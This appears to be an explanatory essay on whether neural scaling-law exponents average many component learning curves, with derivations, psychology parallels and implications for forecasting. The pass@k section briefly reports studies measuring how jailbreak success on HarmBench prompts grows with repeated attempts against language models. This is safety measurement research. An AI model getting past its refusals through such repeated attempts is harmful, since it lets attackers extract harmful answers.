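# Are neural scaling-law exponents averages over many different learning curves, and what would that mean for forecasting AI capabilities?

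## What a scaling exponent measures and what it averages over

Neural scaling laws are empirical formulas that relate a neural network's error to its size, the amount of training data and the amount of computation used to train it. For large language models, the error is usually the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Over wide ranges, the loss falls roughly as a power of these resources, called the scaling exponent, so each tenfold increase cuts the loss by about the same fraction. Developers estimate the exponent on small models and use it to predict the performance of large ones before paying to train them.

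The loss is an average over many separate predictions of easy and hard words, in novels and in computer code. An average can follow a smooth curve that none of its parts follows. The exponent may therefore describe how a network learns, or it may mostly describe the mix of text used to test it. Theorists disagree about which, and the answer affects how far to trust the curve beyond the models it was fitted to.

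### From one prediction to a loss curve

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how the model's loss is calculated. The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, measured in nats. It is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 4.6 for one in a hundred, and zero for certainty. The average over every token in the test text is called the cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity.

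No model can bring this number to zero, because many words could reasonably follow "I really like". Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built that floor into the formula that most later work uses. They trained over 400 models and described the final loss as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, the loss that an ideal predictor would still have. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, even with perfect training. B/D^β is the penalty for taking a finite number of training steps on a finite sample of text. The two penalties add up to the reducible loss, and α and β are the scaling exponents. If one penalty dominates, a plot of the reducible loss with both axes logarithmic is a straight line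 whose slope is the negative of that penalty's exponent. Many people call this formula the Chinchilla law, after the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test it.

### Exponents on different axes

Language models have a separate scaling exponent for each resource, such as parameters, data or compute. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured several of these exponents on transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Their models ranged in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and were trained on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. When they fitted the exponent for one resource, the others were plentiful enough not to limit the model's performance.

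| Resource | Exponent | Effect of ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | loss falls by 16% |
| Data | 0.095 | loss falls by 20% |
| Compute, divided optimally | 0.050 | loss falls by 11% |
| Training steps | 0.76 | the excess loss from stopping early falls by 83% |

If the exponent is 0.08, for example, using ten times as many parameters multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.08, or about 0.83, a cut of about 17%. Halving the reducible loss takes nearly 6,000 times as many parameters.

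The exponent for steps is much larger because it describes progress within one training run, while the other rows compare separate runs. "Data" also means different things in the two papers. Kaplan and colleagues trained a large model on a fixed collection of text and stopped when the test loss no longer fell. Hoffmann and colleagues made no more than one pass through their corpus, so a larger D in their formula means both more text and more training.

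Compute depends on both model size and data, since training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token (C ≈ 6ND). A developer with a fixed compute budget must therefore trade size against data. Minimising the Chinchilla formula under that constraint makes both penalties shrink as C to the power −αβ/(α+β). The compute exponent, αβ/(α+β), is always smaller than either α or β because any increase in compute must be split between size and data.

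Hoffmann and colleagues reported α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, several times the values of 2020. Most of that gap comes from the floor, E. Kaplan and colleagues left it out and fitted the whole loss, since they saw no sign that their models were approaching a minimum. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the Chinchilla formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* and obtained α = 0.35. With unlimited data, their formula gives losses of 2.61, 2.17 and 1.98 at 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion parameters. Each tenfold increase in parameters shrinks the reducible part of the loss by 55%. A power law fitted to the whole loss would have an exponent of 0.08 between the first two sizes and 0.04 between the last two. The same curve can therefore give an exponent of 0.35 for the reducible part and 0.08 for the whole loss, although the close match with Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076 is partly luck, as the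 two groups used different text.

The training recipe also matters, meaning the architecture, optimizer, data and settings that stay fixed while scale varies. Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule for every model, regardless of how long it trained. The learning rate is the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and it normally shrinks towards the end of a run. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of the run and found that short runs then did better than the earlier method had suggested. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times larger with 1.8 times the data, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended scaling both equally.

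Even fits to the same set of runs can yield different exponents. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from a published chart of the Chinchilla experiments and found E = 1.82 and β = 0.37, compared with 1.69 and 0.28 in the original fit. Hoffmann's group confirmed that the difference arose because their fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 added further error, raising the predicted loss from limited data by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

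### What the average contains

Suppose a test set falls into components: single tokens, or tasks, or domains such as fiction and code. Component i has its own loss Li, and a fraction wi of the test tokens belongs to it. The measured loss is then

L = w1·L1 + w2·L2 + w3·L3 + …

This follows from arithmetic and holds for any division of the test set. The floor is likewise a weighted average of the component floors. The formula does not determine whether the components improve in the same way.

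Kaplan and colleagues had some evidence on this in 2020. They reported the loss both as an average over stretches of 1,024 tokens and by token position. For a model of a given size, the loss falls as a power of the position, since later tokens have more preceding text to draw on. Larger models did steadily better at every position except the first, which has no preceding text. Within a single training run, the model learned short-range patterns early and longer-range ones later. So the average combined parts that improved at different times and at least one part that hardly improved.

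The exponent appeared to vary less between domains. The same models, all trained on web pages linked from Reddit, were also tested on two collections of books, on Wikipedia and on Common Crawl, a broad scrape of the web. The loss on each started at a slightly different level but fell with nearly the same exponent as on the training distribution. This is evidence against large differences between domains, but only for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and for collections made up mostly of ordinary prose, none of them dedicated to code or mathematics.

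### Three claims about mixtures

People who call the scaling law a mixture may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one does not support the others.

*Abrupt improvements can add up to a power law.* Each component of the loss might drop suddenly at some scale, or decay exponentially, and the total could still follow a straight line on logarithmic axes if the drops are spread out in the right way. No component would then have a power-law exponent of its own. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) gives the usual intuition that if skills differ in frequency according to a power law, and a model learns the common ones first, the loss decays as a power law. Kaplan and colleagues compared the smooth decline in loss to the smooth growth of an economy, which doesn't reveal the individual technologies behind it.

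Power laws with different exponents can add up to something close to a single power law, with a measured exponent between the largest and smallest of the components' exponents. The sum is never exactly a power law, but over a few orders of magnitude the difference may be too small to notice.

*The measured exponent depends on how much of the test comes from each domain.* Suppose two domains have equal reducible loss and exponents of 0.05 and 0.15. If the test weights them equally, the combined exponent over a tenfold increase in scale is 0.10. For the same models, it is 0.06 if nine tenths of the test comes from the slower-improving domain, and 0.14 if nine tenths comes from the faster one.

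This last claim holds only if the components differ in how their improvements are spread over scales. Suppose that learning fiction and learning code each consist of thousands of abrupt improvements, spread over scales in the same way. Both domains then have the same exponent, and reweighting them changes only the height of the curve. The loss would still be a mixture in the sense of the first claim, even though its exponent would not depend on the weights. Kaplan and colleagues found nearly identical exponents across their text collections, which is consistent with this case.

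Theories disagree about whether the exponent depends on the training text. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the data exponent from measurable properties of text, so a different body of text could have a different exponent. *Neural Scaling Universality* argues that a mechanism common to trained networks fixes the exponents, and that only the coefficients, such as A and B, vary.

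### Evaluation weights and training weights

"Changing the weights" can mean changing either the evaluation weights or the training weights. Evaluation weights are the proportions in which components count towards the measured loss. A researcher can change them without new training by averaging the same component losses in new proportions. Training weights are the proportions of each kind of text in the training data. Changing these produces different models, so the component curves change too. More code in training will normally improve predictions of code and may help or hurt predictions of fiction.

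The effect of weighting some training data more heavily can also depend on scale. The survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) describes a study called AutoScale in which high-quality text such as Wikipedia helped small models but lost its advantage in larger ones, which gained more from diverse web text. A data change whose effect varies with scale in this way would change a scaling curve's slope as well as its height.

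The data used to train language models has changed a great deal over time. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training corpora and public model recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025. At a small compute budget of 10^19 operations, better data had cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. They scored their models on question-answering benchmarks because they did not think loss on a fixed text was a fair way to compare models trained on different data.

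OpenAI's published record is a comparison of that kind. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluation organisation METR, describe it as the log-perplexity of 13 models on held-out text from OpenAI's own codebase. The evaluation weights are therefore constant and entirely on code, while the training weights could change from model to model. Raschka lists the share of code in the training mix among the things developers still tune. A larger share could lower this loss without an equal gain elsewhere.

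Comparisons between companies are harder still. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that scores vary with the data set and with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. For exponents, the tokenizer is less of a problem than the data set. Kaplan and colleagues point out that changing the tokenizer's vocabulary should multiply the whole loss by a constant factor, which does not change the slope on logarithmic axes.

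### Extending the line

Forecasters use the exponent to predict how models that have not yet been built will perform. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes perplexity as a shared measure of progress for AI developers. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, has reservations about limits based on loss, but he agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the initial phase of learning from text. Such forecasts take an exponent fitted over a few orders of magnitude and assume that it stays the same at larger scales. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, urges caution about this extrapolation and treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, because slopes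 differ between experimental regimes. If the exponent is an average over components that improve at different rates, that is a specific reason to expect it to drift, since the make-up of the remaining loss changes as scale grows.

The two Chinchilla fits nearly agree within the range of the experiments but diverge when extrapolated beyond it. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, well inside that range, the original formula gives a loss of 2.36 and the refit gives 2.37. For 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, they give 1.79 and 1.88. The reducible part of that loss is 0.10 nats under the original formula and 0.06 under the refit.

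A better formula does not always make extrapolation much more accurate. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with an alternative that links model size and data differently. On one full grid of training runs, the Chinchilla formula explained 99.5% of the variance, yet its error far outside the fitted range was about three times its error inside. The alternative roughly halved the error inside the range but reduced it only slightly far outside. When both formulas were fitted to a sparser set of runs, the alternative was much more accurate far outside the range as well.

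Kaplan and colleagues found a contradiction in their own extrapolations. Their compute law implied that, as the compute budget grew, model size should grow quickly and data slowly. At large enough budgets, it predicted a lower loss than their data law allowed for that little data. The two predictions crossed near 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats, with the scale figures uncertain by about a factor of ten either way. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the laws must fail at or before that point. The crossing was at roughly 9 × 10^23 operations, and DeepMind's Gopher model later used 5.8 × 10^23. The advice to grow data slowly was the part that failed. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on the same compute budget as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data, and it performed better.

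A change in training recipe can change the slope of a trend over time even if every scaling exponent stays the same. Cotra and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. That chart plots log-perplexity against calendar time, so its slope combines growth in compute with changes in data and method. Raschka would like to see the same points plotted against training compute, which is the kind of chart needed to read off a scaling exponent.

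## How many abrupt or exponential improvements add up to a power law

Suppose a model learns each component of its loss abruptly, at some scale. The components learned during the first tenfold increase in scale account for half of the reducible loss, those learned during the second for a quarter, those learned during the third for an eighth, and so on. The remaining loss then halves with every factor of ten, so it follows a power law with an exponent of 0.30. The exponent depends only on how much loss disappears at each scale.

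### The general result

A component's learning time, τ, is the scale at which its loss drops. Scale, x, can be training steps, data or model size, whichever is growing. We assume that all components share one curve, f, which falls from 1 to 0, and differ only in how far they stretch it. At scale x, a component still has a fraction f(x/τ) of its original reducible loss. For an abrupt improvement, f(x/τ) is 1 until x reaches τ and 0 afterwards. For an exponential improvement, f(x/τ) = e^(−x/τ).

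The other ingredient is the density ρ(τ), which measures how much of the initial loss belongs to components with learning times near τ. It counts loss, so a thousand rare skills matter as much as one common skill if they hold the same total. Assume that above some shortest learning time τ₀ this density falls as a power:

ρ(τ) = C·τ^(−1−α)

The total reducible loss adds up what every component has left:

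R(x) = ∫ ρ(τ)·f(x/τ) dτ

Now replace τ with the ratio u = x/τ. All the powers of x then move outside the integral:

R(x) = C·x^(−α) · ∫ u^(α−1)·f(u) du, with u running from 0 to x/τ₀

Once x is much larger than τ₀, the integral is nearly constant, so the total falls as x^(−α). The shape of the component curve affects only that constant, which is 1/α for abrupt improvements and Γ(α) for exponential ones, where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. With α = 0.3, the constants are 3.33 and 2.99, so the two totals differ by about 11% but have the same exponent.

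*Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) applies this calculation to the number of layers in a network. In its simplified model, the error on each feature shrinks exponentially as layers are added, at a rate that varies by feature. The total error falls as a power of depth if the features' characteristic depths have a broad power-law distribution.

If exponential components have learning times of 1, 10, 100 and so on without end, and each accounts for half as much loss as the one before, their total stays within 2% of an exact power law at every scale beyond the shortest learning time. Abrupt components at the same spacing produce a visible staircase, and it takes nearly twenty of them for every factor of ten to match the smoothness of the exponential sum. With either kind, if the series stops at some longest learning time, the total drops below the power law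 well before x reaches that time.

The result holds only if f falls fast enough for the integral to converge. Suppose f has a power-law tail, with f(u) shrinking as u^(−β) when u is large. (This β is unrelated to the data exponent in the Chinchilla formula.) If β is larger than α, the integral converges and the total falls as x^(−α). If β is smaller, the integral keeps growing as x^(α−β), and the total falls only as x^(−β). The exponent of the total is therefore the smaller of α and β. When the two are equal, the total falls as x^(−α) times log x.

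When β is smaller than α, the loss remaining in components with short learning times shrinks slowly and eventually exceeds the loss from everything the model has yet to learn. For example, if each component falls as 1/(1+u), then β = 1. A spread of learning times with α = 0.3 gives a total exponent of 0.3, but a spread with α = 1.5 gives 1. The exponents that Kaplan's and Hoffmann's groups measured for parameters and data are all below 0.4, so the spread of learning times would set them even if the components had tails as slow as 1/x.

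### A mixture with an exact formula

A gamma distribution of rates makes the calculation exact at every scale. An exponential component with learning time τ has the rate μ = 1/τ, the fraction of its loss that disappears per small unit of x. A gamma distribution is a standard distribution over positive numbers, with a density proportional to μ^(α−1)·e^(−bμ) and a mean of α/b. Its shape parameter α controls how many rates lie close to zero. Averaging e^(−μx) over such rates gives

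(1 + x/b)^(−α)

The formula above follows from multiplying e^(−bμ) by e^(−μx), which gives e^(−(b+x)μ). The integrand is therefore proportional to a gamma density with b + x in place of b, and the integral equals the ratio of the two normalising constants. Near μ = 0 the original density behaves as μ^(α−1), which becomes τ^(−1−α) in terms of learning times, as the general result requires.

With α = 0.5 and b = 1, the mean rate is 0.5. The table compares this mixture with a single exponential of the same mean rate.

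| x | Loss left in the mixture | Local exponent of the mixture | Loss left in the single exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 2 × 10^−22 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 7 × 10^−218 |

At x = 100 the mixture still has a tenth of its initial loss, while the single exponential has effectively none. The difference comes mostly from the 11% or so of components with rates below 0.01, which by then account for 84% of the remaining loss. The mean rate, weighted by remaining loss, has fallen from 0.5 to 0.005. Each component keeps improving at a constant proportional rate, but the total improves more and more slowly because the fast components make up a shrinking share of the loss.

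*Power laws of learning and forgetting*, a paper in mathematical psychology, proves the gamma formula for a class of students who learn at different rates. It also shows that no other distribution of rates gives exactly this average at every x. Other distributions can still give an average that approaches a power law as x grows. The average falls as 1/x, for example, when rates are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, or when they follow the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on zero. In both cases the density at a rate of zero is finite and above zero, which is enough to make the exponent 1.

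### Where the power law ends

If the rates vary little, the loss becomes too small to observe before it follows the limiting power law. For example, with the mean rate still at 0.5 but α = 50 and b = 100, the rates typically differ from their mean by only about 14%. At x = 10, the mixture has 0.0085 of its initial loss left, close to the 0.0067 of a single exponential. The mixture still approaches a power law with an exponent of 50, but at x = 100 the local exponent is only 25 and less than 10⁻¹⁵ of the initial loss remains.

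The power law also breaks down as x approaches the longest learning time. *Some Aspects on Dynamics of Nonequilibrium Systems*, a physics thesis, finds that a finite set of exponentials produces a power law over several factors of ten, followed by an exponential cutoff at the slowest rate. Kaplan and colleagues tested models that ranged in size over more than six factors of ten. If their loss curve is a sum of abrupt or exponential improvements, the learning times must cover a similarly wide range.

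When improvements are abrupt, it can be hard to tell from the loss curve that they are about to end. In the earlier example, the loss halves with every tenfold increase in x. If the longest learning time is a million, the reducible loss becomes x^(−0.3) − 1/64, because there are no components left to learn after that. Someone who knew the true floor, E, would see the local exponent rise from 0.30 to 0.34 at x = 1,000, 0.40 at 10,000 and 0.60 at 100,000. But forecasters usually estimate the floor from the same curve, and their fit would hide this rise by placing E slightly too low. The fitted power law would match every measurement up to a million, then wrongly predict further improvement.

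### The dispute over practice and forgetting

Psychologists met the same problem in data on human learning. Many had reported that people speed up with practice, or forget what they have learned, along a power-law curve. Such a curve falls by a smaller fraction in each successive interval, whereas an exponential falls by the same fraction every time. Theories of memory had to explain whichever curve was real, but most published curves were averages over people, items or trials.

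Average forgetting can seem to slow down even when each person forgets at a constant rate. If one person forgets 90% of what remains each day and another forgets 10%, their average retention is 50% after one day, 41% after two and 36.5% after three. The average loses 50% on the first day, 18% of what remained on the second and 11% on the third.

According to *On the time course of short-term forgetting*, Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort reanalysed 40 data sets in 2000, covering 475 people in 24 experiments on learning a skill. An exponential described the individual curves better than a power function in more than 80% of cases, and averaging biased the result towards a power function. The paper reports a similar pattern for the sense of balance. For individuals, the best power function had an error on average 31% larger than the best exponential. When a single curve was fitted to all 921 data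 points together, the difference was negligible.

Averaging exponential learning curves produces an apparent power law only when the learning rates differ widely. With moderate random variation between people, the average can stay closer to an exponential. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* simulated noise-free exponential learners with widely varying rates, and found that a power function fitted the average better once there were more than a few learners. When the rates varied very little, an exponential fitted better. Noise can also produce a false power law, particularly when scores cannot fall below zero.

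Defenders of the power law replied that they got nearly the same results with geometric averages, which combine exponentials into another exponential and so cannot create a false power law. They also found that a power function described individual people's forgetting much better than an exponential did. A later experiment, which tested recall from one minute to 28 days after study, did not settle the question. An exponential fit the individual data best, but a statistical comparison that allowed for how well each function can fit data generated by the other favoured the power function.

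The evidence on practice has moved further from a simple power law. *Refining the Law of Practice* compared candidate curves using statistical models that avoid averaging artefacts and allow for some curves being more flexible than others. In a clear majority of the experimental tasks, the results supported a delayed exponential, which is an exponential with a slow start. However, Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, found that several power laws joined end to end described 25,280 individual curves of 500 measurements each better than a single power law did. Performance dipped briefly at the joins and then usually rose above its earlier level, which suggests that people were changing strategy. Averaging would hide those joins, but the pieces between them were power laws rather than exponentials.

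*Power laws of learning and forgetting* points out that even a single student's curve is an average over items, such as the words of a foreign language, and that each item may consist of features learned at different rates. A person's power-law curve could therefore still be a mixture of exponential curves for items or features. *Why Empirical Forgetting Curves Deviate from Actual Forgetting Rates* (2025) likewise warns against treating a forgetting curve as the rate at which individual memories disappear. A language model's power law on a single domain of text could also be a mixture of this kind.

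### Repeated attempts by language models

One closely studied case in AI is how often a model solves a problem when it can try many times. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k independent attempts is correct. Earlier work found that the negative logarithm of pass@k falls roughly as a power of k. When most problems are solved, this quantity nearly equals the share of problems left unsolved.

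Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, asked how repeated attempts at a set of problems can produce a power law. If a model solves a problem with probability p on one attempt, the probability that all k attempts fail is (1−p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. With p = 0.01, all attempts fail 37% of the time after a hundred attempts and about 0.004% of the time after a thousand. A power law therefore has to come from differences in p between problems.

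The data came from two existing collections of results. One covers seven Pythia models, which are openly available language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on 128 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH. The other covers attempts to jailbreak commercial and open models (to get harmful answers that the models should refuse) using 159 prompts from the benchmark HarmBench. The failure rate fell exponentially on each problem and prompt. For the Pythia models, the average followed power laws with exponents from 0.19 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest.

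The exponential curve for each problem follows from the independence of the attempts, so the distribution of p is more informative. For small p, (1−p)^k is close to e^(−pk), so p corresponds to the rate μ. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of p is proportional to p^(α−1) near zero, the average failure rate falls as k^(−α) for large k. They also prove, under mild conditions, that a power law in k with exponent α requires that density near zero. For the largest Pythia model, α = 0.37 would mean that the share of problems with a success probability below some small p falls by only 57% when p becomes ten times smaller. Very hard problems are therefore common enough to account for most of the average failure rate after many attempts.

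The exception was Llama 3 8B Instruct, where the failure rate of jailbreaks fell faster than any power law. Every prompt succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so the distribution lacked the long tail of very small success probabilities that a power law needs. On each individual prompt, the failure rate still fell exponentially, as it did for the other models.

These exponents depend on both the model and the set of problems. Different Pythia models have different exponents on the same 128 problems. For a single model, removing the hardest problems would eventually turn the power law into an exponential. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers may produce the necessary spread of difficulty by choosing problems neither too easy nor too hard, and that researchers may be more likely to report curves that follow power laws.

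The theorem also describes the limit of many attempts, and much of the measured curve covers too few attempts to be near that limit. The fitted law for the largest Pythia model gives a success rate of 1.6% after one attempt, 47% after 100 and 87% after 10,000. The negative logarithm of the success rate is close to the failure rate only towards the end of that range. With still more attempts, the average failure rate must eventually fall exponentially, because the set has only 128 problems, provided the model can solve even the hardest one.

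### Forecasting from the distribution

The distribution of p offers another way to forecast. The usual method measures pass@k for small k and extends a straight line on logarithmic axes. Schaeffer and colleagues instead estimate the distribution of p across problems and use it to calculate pass@k for large k. Problems with no successes in the sample are still informative, because their number indicates how much of the distribution lies below the smallest measurable probability. In tests on synthetic data with a known exponent, this method's relative error was about ten times smaller than the straight-line method's. The straight-line method needed between 100 and 10,000 times as many samples to reach the same accuracy.

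Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) put both methods to a harder test in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, using 10,000 real attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems from mathematics, programming and jailbreaking benchmarks. They gave the methods only a small part of these data and compared the predictions with the full results. The straight-line method often predicted success rates above 100%. The earlier distributional method did better but consistently underestimated success after many attempts, because it grouped problems into bins too coarse for the smallest probabilities.

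Their own method fits the distribution directly to the number of successes and failures on each problem, and allocates more of the sampling budget to the hardest ones. It gave the closest predictions across the models and benchmarks they tried, partly because it doesn't assume a power law. At small k, a steep but short-lived decline can dominate the average, and a straight line fitted there misses the slower decline that dominates at larger k.

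The method has limits where forecasts of rare events would matter most. Even 10,000 attempts are too few to measure success probabilities much below one in 10,000, and companies with hundreds of millions of users need predictions for far more attempts. The calculation also assumes that each attempt starts fresh, so it doesn't cover a model that corrects its code after seeing an error message or an attacker who changes a prompt after each refusal.

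Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that pretraining loss might similarly be a sum of many functions of compute that decline at different rates. A clean power law would then appear only at large scale, once the slowest-declining power law dominates, which might explain why researchers often leave the smallest models out of their fits. This is a hypothesis. The chance of failing a problem falls exponentially with repeated attempts because the attempts are independent, but nothing comparable guarantees the shape of a component's loss as a model gets larger or trains on more data.

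### Why the total does not reveal its components

A power law on its own is weak evidence for any of these mechanisms. The curve (1+x)^(−0.5), for example, could come from the gamma mixture of exponentials described above, a mixture of abrupt improvements, or a single process that follows this curve throughout.

Abrupt improvements can reproduce any loss curve that only falls, whether or not it is a power law, because one can choose when each component is learned so that the drops at each scale add up to the fall in total loss there. Predicting the shape of the total curve therefore requires an independent reason to expect a particular distribution of learning times, in addition to the assumption that learning is abrupt. The quantization model, for example, derives that distribution from skills whose frequencies follow a power law.

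Exponential components allow fewer curve shapes than abrupt ones. As the fast components drop out, the fraction of the remaining reducible loss that disappears per unit of x can only shrink or stay constant, so a reducible loss that stays flat and then drops steeply cannot be a sum of pure exponentials. If the components are known to be exponential, a perfectly measured curve determines their rates. But *Power laws of learning and forgetting* shows three very different rate distributions whose averages differ visibly only at the start, so a little noise would make them hard to tell apart.

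How well past progress predicts future progress depends on whether the components improve exponentially or abruptly. An exponential component improves slightly long before x reaches its learning time. In repeated sampling, for example, a problem that a model solves once in a thousand attempts has about a 10% chance of being solved at least once in the first hundred, so early attempts give some information about later ones. An abrupt component doesn't improve at all until x reaches its learning time. Before then, the curve is the same whether that learning time is just beyond the largest model tested or a thousand times further away. Telling the two kinds of component apart requires measuring them individually, such as by tracking the loss on individual tokens during training.

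## What happens when power laws with different exponents are added

Suppose each component of the loss follows its own power law, but some fall faster than others. For example, predictions of computer code might improve quickly with scale, while predictions of people's names improve slowly. As scale grows, the fast components shrink and the slow ones make up more of the remaining loss, so the total loss curve flattens on logarithmic axes.

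### The exponent as a weighted average

Write the loss as

L(x) = w₁·x^(−α₁) + w₂·x^(−α₂) + w₃·x^(−α₃) + …

Here x is the scale relative to the smallest model, which has x = 1, and wi is the loss that component i contributes at that point. Each wi already includes the component's evaluation weight. At any larger scale, the component's loss share is

si = wi·x^(−αi) / L(x)

The local exponent is −d ln L / d ln x. Differentiating a term with respect to ln x multiplies it by −αi, so

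α(x) = s₁·α₁ + s₂·α₂ + s₃·α₃ + …

The local exponent of the total loss is the average of the component exponents, weighted by each component's share of that loss. So a domain that makes up half of the test tokens has little effect on the exponent if the model already predicts it almost perfectly.

The shares change with scale. A component that falls faster than the total loses share, and one that falls more slowly gains it:

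dsi/d ln x = si·(α(x) − αi)

Multiplying by αi and adding up the components gives

dα/d ln x = −[s₁·(α₁ − α(x))² + s₂·(α₂ − α(x))² + …]

The bracket is the variance of the component exponents, weighted by each component's share of the loss. A variance is never negative, so the local exponent never rises. It stays constant if all the component exponents are equal, and otherwise falls towards the smallest.

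*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) proves the same formula for the effort needed to keep a model at a fixed safety standard, a quantity that grows with scale. As scale increases, the fastest-growing component dominates the sum, so the local exponent rises. Canale also proves that a straight line fitted to such a sum on logarithmic axes underestimates it at every scale beyond the fitted range. For a loss curve, this makes the forecast too optimistic. Canale ran a pilot on Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, measuring the training compute needed to correct risky stated attitudes. It grew with an overall exponent of 0.48, but the local exponent approached 1 among the largest models. A mixture of power laws would produce this pattern, but other mechanisms could too.

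A related result holds for kernel regression, a classical prediction method whose learning curves are simple enough to derive. Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws*, give its data exponent as 2s/(2s + ρ), where s measures the smoothness of the function to be learned and ρ the redundancy of the data. When the training data mix several domains, the largest ρ sets the exponent in the limit of unlimited data. The proportions of the mix affect how soon the curve gets close to this limit but not the limit itself, as long as the most redundant domain keeps some weight.

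### A wide spread of exponents

The table shows the sum of two components with exponents of 0.1 and 0.4, each contributing half of the loss at x = 1. Its last column extrapolates a straight line from the initial slope.

| x | Share of the slow component | Local exponent | Loss | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 67% | 0.20 | 0.596 | 0.562 |
| 1,000 | 89% | 0.13 | 0.282 | 0.178 |
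| 1,000,000 | 98% | 0.105 | 0.128 | 0.032 |

The forecast is only 6% too low after a tenfold increase in scale, but four times too low after a millionfold increase. The true loss reaches 0.032 at an x of about 10¹², a million times larger than forecast.

The rate of flattening is limited because the variance has a maximum. The variance is largest when the slowest and fastest components each make up half of the loss, and it then equals a quarter of the squared difference between their exponents. With exponents of 0.1 and 0.4, the local exponent can fall by at most about 0.05 for each tenfold increase in scale.

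A sharp bend is therefore evidence against a simple mixture of power laws. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) found that improvement slows abruptly early in language model training, so the loss curves look like straight lines joined at a corner on logarithmic axes. For a slow component's share of the loss to rise from 10% to 90% over a tenfold increase in training, its exponent would have to differ from the fast component's by about 1.9. A group of components that fall exponentially early in training could produce such a corner more easily. So could a change in how the network learns, which is the paper's interpretation.

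### A narrow spread of exponents

Two equal components with exponents of 0.06 and 0.10 have a mean exponent of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.02, so the variance is 0.0004. A millionfold increase in scale adds 13.8 to ln x, which lowers the local exponent by only about 0.0004 × 13.8 ≈ 0.006, to just under 0.075. A single straight line on logarithmic axes can stay within 0.5% of the total throughout. A line extended from the initial slope is only about 4% too low at the end.

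The exponent of this mixture drifts by only 0.002 over a factor of 100 in model size, which few experiments could detect. According to a formula given by Canale, fitting a line to five models evenly spaced over that range, with losses that scatter by 1% around the line, determines the exponent to within about 0.009 either way.

A sum of power laws can look like a single power law only if the exponents are close together. If the local exponent of the reducible loss drifts by less than 0.01 over six orders of magnitude, the standard deviation of the component exponents, weighted by each component's share of the loss, can average no more than about 0.027 over that range.

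### Changing the mix of the test

Reweighting the test changes every wi and so changes the loss shares. In the example with exponents of 0.1 and 0.4, if the reweighted test gives the fast component nine times the weight of the slow one, the local exponent at x = 1 rises from 0.25 to 0.37. At x = 1,000,000 it rises only from 0.105 to 0.137, because so little of the fast component's loss is left.

With two components, reweighting changes the slope in the same way as moving along the original curve. The ninefold change has the same effect as going back to a scale about 1,500 times smaller, since 1,500 to the power 0.3 is about 9. On a test that gives more weight to fast-improving material, the curve therefore still flattens, but at a larger scale.

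The exponent stays between 0.1 and 0.4 for any choice of evaluation weights, because an average lies between the smallest and largest of its values. This limit does not apply to training weights, which change the component curves. How much exponents differ between real domains is an empirical question.

### When a slow component looks like a floor

The same formula covers the irreducible loss E, which is a component with an exponent of zero because E·x⁰ is constant. If the rest of the loss follows one power law, the local exponent of the whole loss is that law's exponent multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. This is why the refitted Chinchilla formula gave a much smaller exponent for the whole loss than for the reducible part. With unlimited data, the reducible share is 30% at 100 million parameters and 8% at 10 billion.

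Leaving out the floor therefore makes the fitted exponent too small. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fits the losses of six Pythia models, all trained on 300 billion tokens, with and without a floor. Omitting the floor nearly halves the exponent and makes the squared error almost ten times larger.

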